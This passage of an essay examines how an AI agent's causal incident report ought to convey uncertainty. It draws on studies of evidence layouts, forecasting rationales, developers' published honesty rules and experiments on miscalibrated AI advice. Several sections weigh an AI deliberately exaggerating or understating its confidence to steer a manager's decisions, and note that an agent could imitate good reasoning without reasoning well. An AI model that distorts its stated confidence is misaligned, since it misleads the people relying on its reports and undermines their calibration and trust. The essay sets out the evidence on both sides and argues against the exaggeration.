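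If the agent includes a table, it should probably put the causes in rows. Dhami and colleagues gave 161 students and staff at a British university the same evidence in three layouts, and designed one task so that people who counted only supporting evidence would choose the first of two hypotheses. In ACH's layout, 62% chose it, as did 67% of those who read the evidence as text. Only 39% did when each hypothesis had its own row, perhaps because they could read everything about one hypothesis before moving to the next. This is a single experiment with artificial tasks, but the change takes no extra work.

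Professional analysts may need less help than ACH is designed to give. In a second study, Dhami and colleagues found that 66% of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied on supporting evidence and 15% relied on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. When the credibility of the evidence changed, 98% of those who weighed both sides changed their choice accordingly, compared with only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence, though that group had just nine people.

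### What accurate forecasters write

Forecasting tournaments show which kinds of written reasoning accompany accurate judgements. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model score 55,463 rationales on 60 features, then compared the scores with forecast accuracy. Rationales that were concrete, factual and consistent with the stated probability tended to accompany more accurate forecasts, while those that oversimplified, expressed extreme confidence or focused on supporting evidence tended to accompany less accurate ones.

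A 2022 study by Karvetski and others found that one of the best signs of an accurate forecaster was the use of a comparison class, which means asking how often similar events have turned out a certain way. This is why the second report mentions the last 20 failures. In the 2026 data, 77% of forecasters' rationales used causal reasoning and only 19% used statistical reasoning.

These results are correlations, and some are weak. The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. It was better at identifying poor forecasters than the best ones. Skilled forecasters may also write better rationales even if the writing doesn't improve their forecasts. An agent trained to include these features could therefore imitate good reasoning without reasoning well. The results also come from a tournament that scored forecasts,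 so they may not apply to explanations of past events.

The study also gives a reason not to let readers grade the reports. Human ratings of the rationales correlated at 0.62 with a measure of length, and that measure had almost no relation to the accuracy of single forecasts. The researchers had expected a feature they called "wallowing in uncertainty" to mark poor forecasters, but forecasters who showed it were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.12).

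### Developers' written rules

AI companies also publish rules on expressing doubt. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, included a rule of thumb that a model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It also ranked hedged answers above confident ones when the answer is wrong, but below them when it is right. Under the rule of thumb, the payment agent should mention database overload, because a 25% risk affects the manager's decision about the engineer.

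In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to be calibrated, to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have, and not to create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. An agent that was 60% confident and wrote the first report would break both rules. Such documents set out what developers want, and a company still has to test whether the models comply.

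### The case for exaggerating confidence

A Stanford experiment suggests that honest confidence may not serve people best. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), participants answered two-choice questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes, then saw advice and revised their answers. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated. The researchers used data on how people respond to advice to work out how far to exaggerate that confidence, without changing which answer the advice favoured.

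Exaggeration improved people's final answers. In a follow-up with British participants, exaggerated advice raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points more than honest advice did on the paintings, and by 1.7 points more on the cities. The gain was statistically significant when the researchers combined the American and British results.

*"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, explains that people often ignored advice given with 60 to 70% confidence but responded to advice given with 80 to 90%. Suppose the manager ignores any cause below 80%, and his own guesses are right 50% of the time. If the agent honestly reports 70% confidence in its best explanation, he follows his own guess. If it exaggerates to 80%, he follows the agent and is right 70% of the time.

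But this works only if the agent is more accurate than its reader. If an experienced engineer's guesses are right 80% of the time, the same exaggeration lowers her accuracy by 10 points. In the experiment, the advice was right 78 to 90% of the time, and people without advice were right 64 to 73% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts. They acknowledge that their method can mislead people and say it is not yet suitable for practical use.

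An exaggeration that improves one decision can make another worse. Suppose the agent raises the reported probability of the settings change from 60% to 80% and reduces the other causes in proportion, which lowers database overload from 25% to 12.5%. If keeping the engineer on call tonight costs $4,000, it is worthwhile only when the risk of overload is above 20%, so the manager sends her home. He saves $4,000 but accepts an average loss of $5,000 (25% of $20,000).

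The Stanford result is compatible with what looks like the strongest evidence against exaggeration, *Too Sure for Our Own Good* by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues. In that experiment, 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles with simulated AI advice that was right half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 points when the AI's confidence was "calibrated" and by only 2 when it was not. But "calibrated" here meant that the AI was confident when right and unsure when wrong, which is closer to discrimination. The experiment therefore shows that being sure of wrong answers is harmful, whereas the Stanford method raises all confidence levels and keeps their order.

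A better objection to exaggeration is its effect over time. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), people at first accepted 62% of an overconfident AI's wrong answers. After about 40 rounds, with feedback after each, they accepted 19% because they had learned to discount its confidence. Once readers learn to discount exaggeration, it no longer persuades them, and they will also underrate an honest adviser. The task made learning easy, because the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly.

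Without feedback, people may never make the correction, as the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments showed. Exaggeration would therefore last longest in causal reports, where it is hardest to detect.

An AI's exaggerated confidence can also affect how people judge themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's. Most participants were already overconfident, though less so than the AI, and the change made their calibration worse.

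An AI that understates its confidence may help people improve their own judgement. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices learned to judge whether images of blood cells showed signs of cancer. Those who saw figures that understated a highly accurate AI's confidence later reduced their own calibration error by about a third when working without it. Those who saw well-calibrated figures did not improve. Overstating confidence may instead help people use good advice when they receive it, so one distorted figure can't provide both benefits.

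The second report influences the manager more openly, by including a recommendation that engineers undo the change while leaving the likelihood at 60%. The recommendation can be firm despite uncertain evidence because the change is easy to undo. If the manager still ignores honest figures, the company should first try a clearer recommendation.

### Length, caveats and wrong numbers

The second report has 216 words and the first has 50, so a busy manager may not read to the end. But the second report's opening paragraph has only 55 words and contains everything he needs to decide about the engineer. The rest is for the people who will check the agent's work. The agent should send both groups the same text, so that the manager doesn't get a shorter version that leaves out the doubt.

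Another objection is that agents will fill their reports with standard warnings such as "this analysis may contain errors". A warning that appears in every report can't help the manager tell a doubtful explanation from a sound one, and he will soon skip it. The agent should include a caveat only if it changes a likelihood, a decision or the next check. "The database logs from 1 to 2 a.m. are missing" passes this test.

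The most serious objection is that the 60% may be wrong. The figure then makes a poor estimate look careful, and Fregosi and colleagues' participants often followed wrong advice that came with high confidence. The single-cause story has the same problem, since it presents the same explanation as certain. With a number, the company can at least compare the agent's confidence with its results on planted failures, and print that record beside the estimate. If the agent's figures in that record are no higher for right explanations than for wrong ones, the report should give the base rates from past failures instead.
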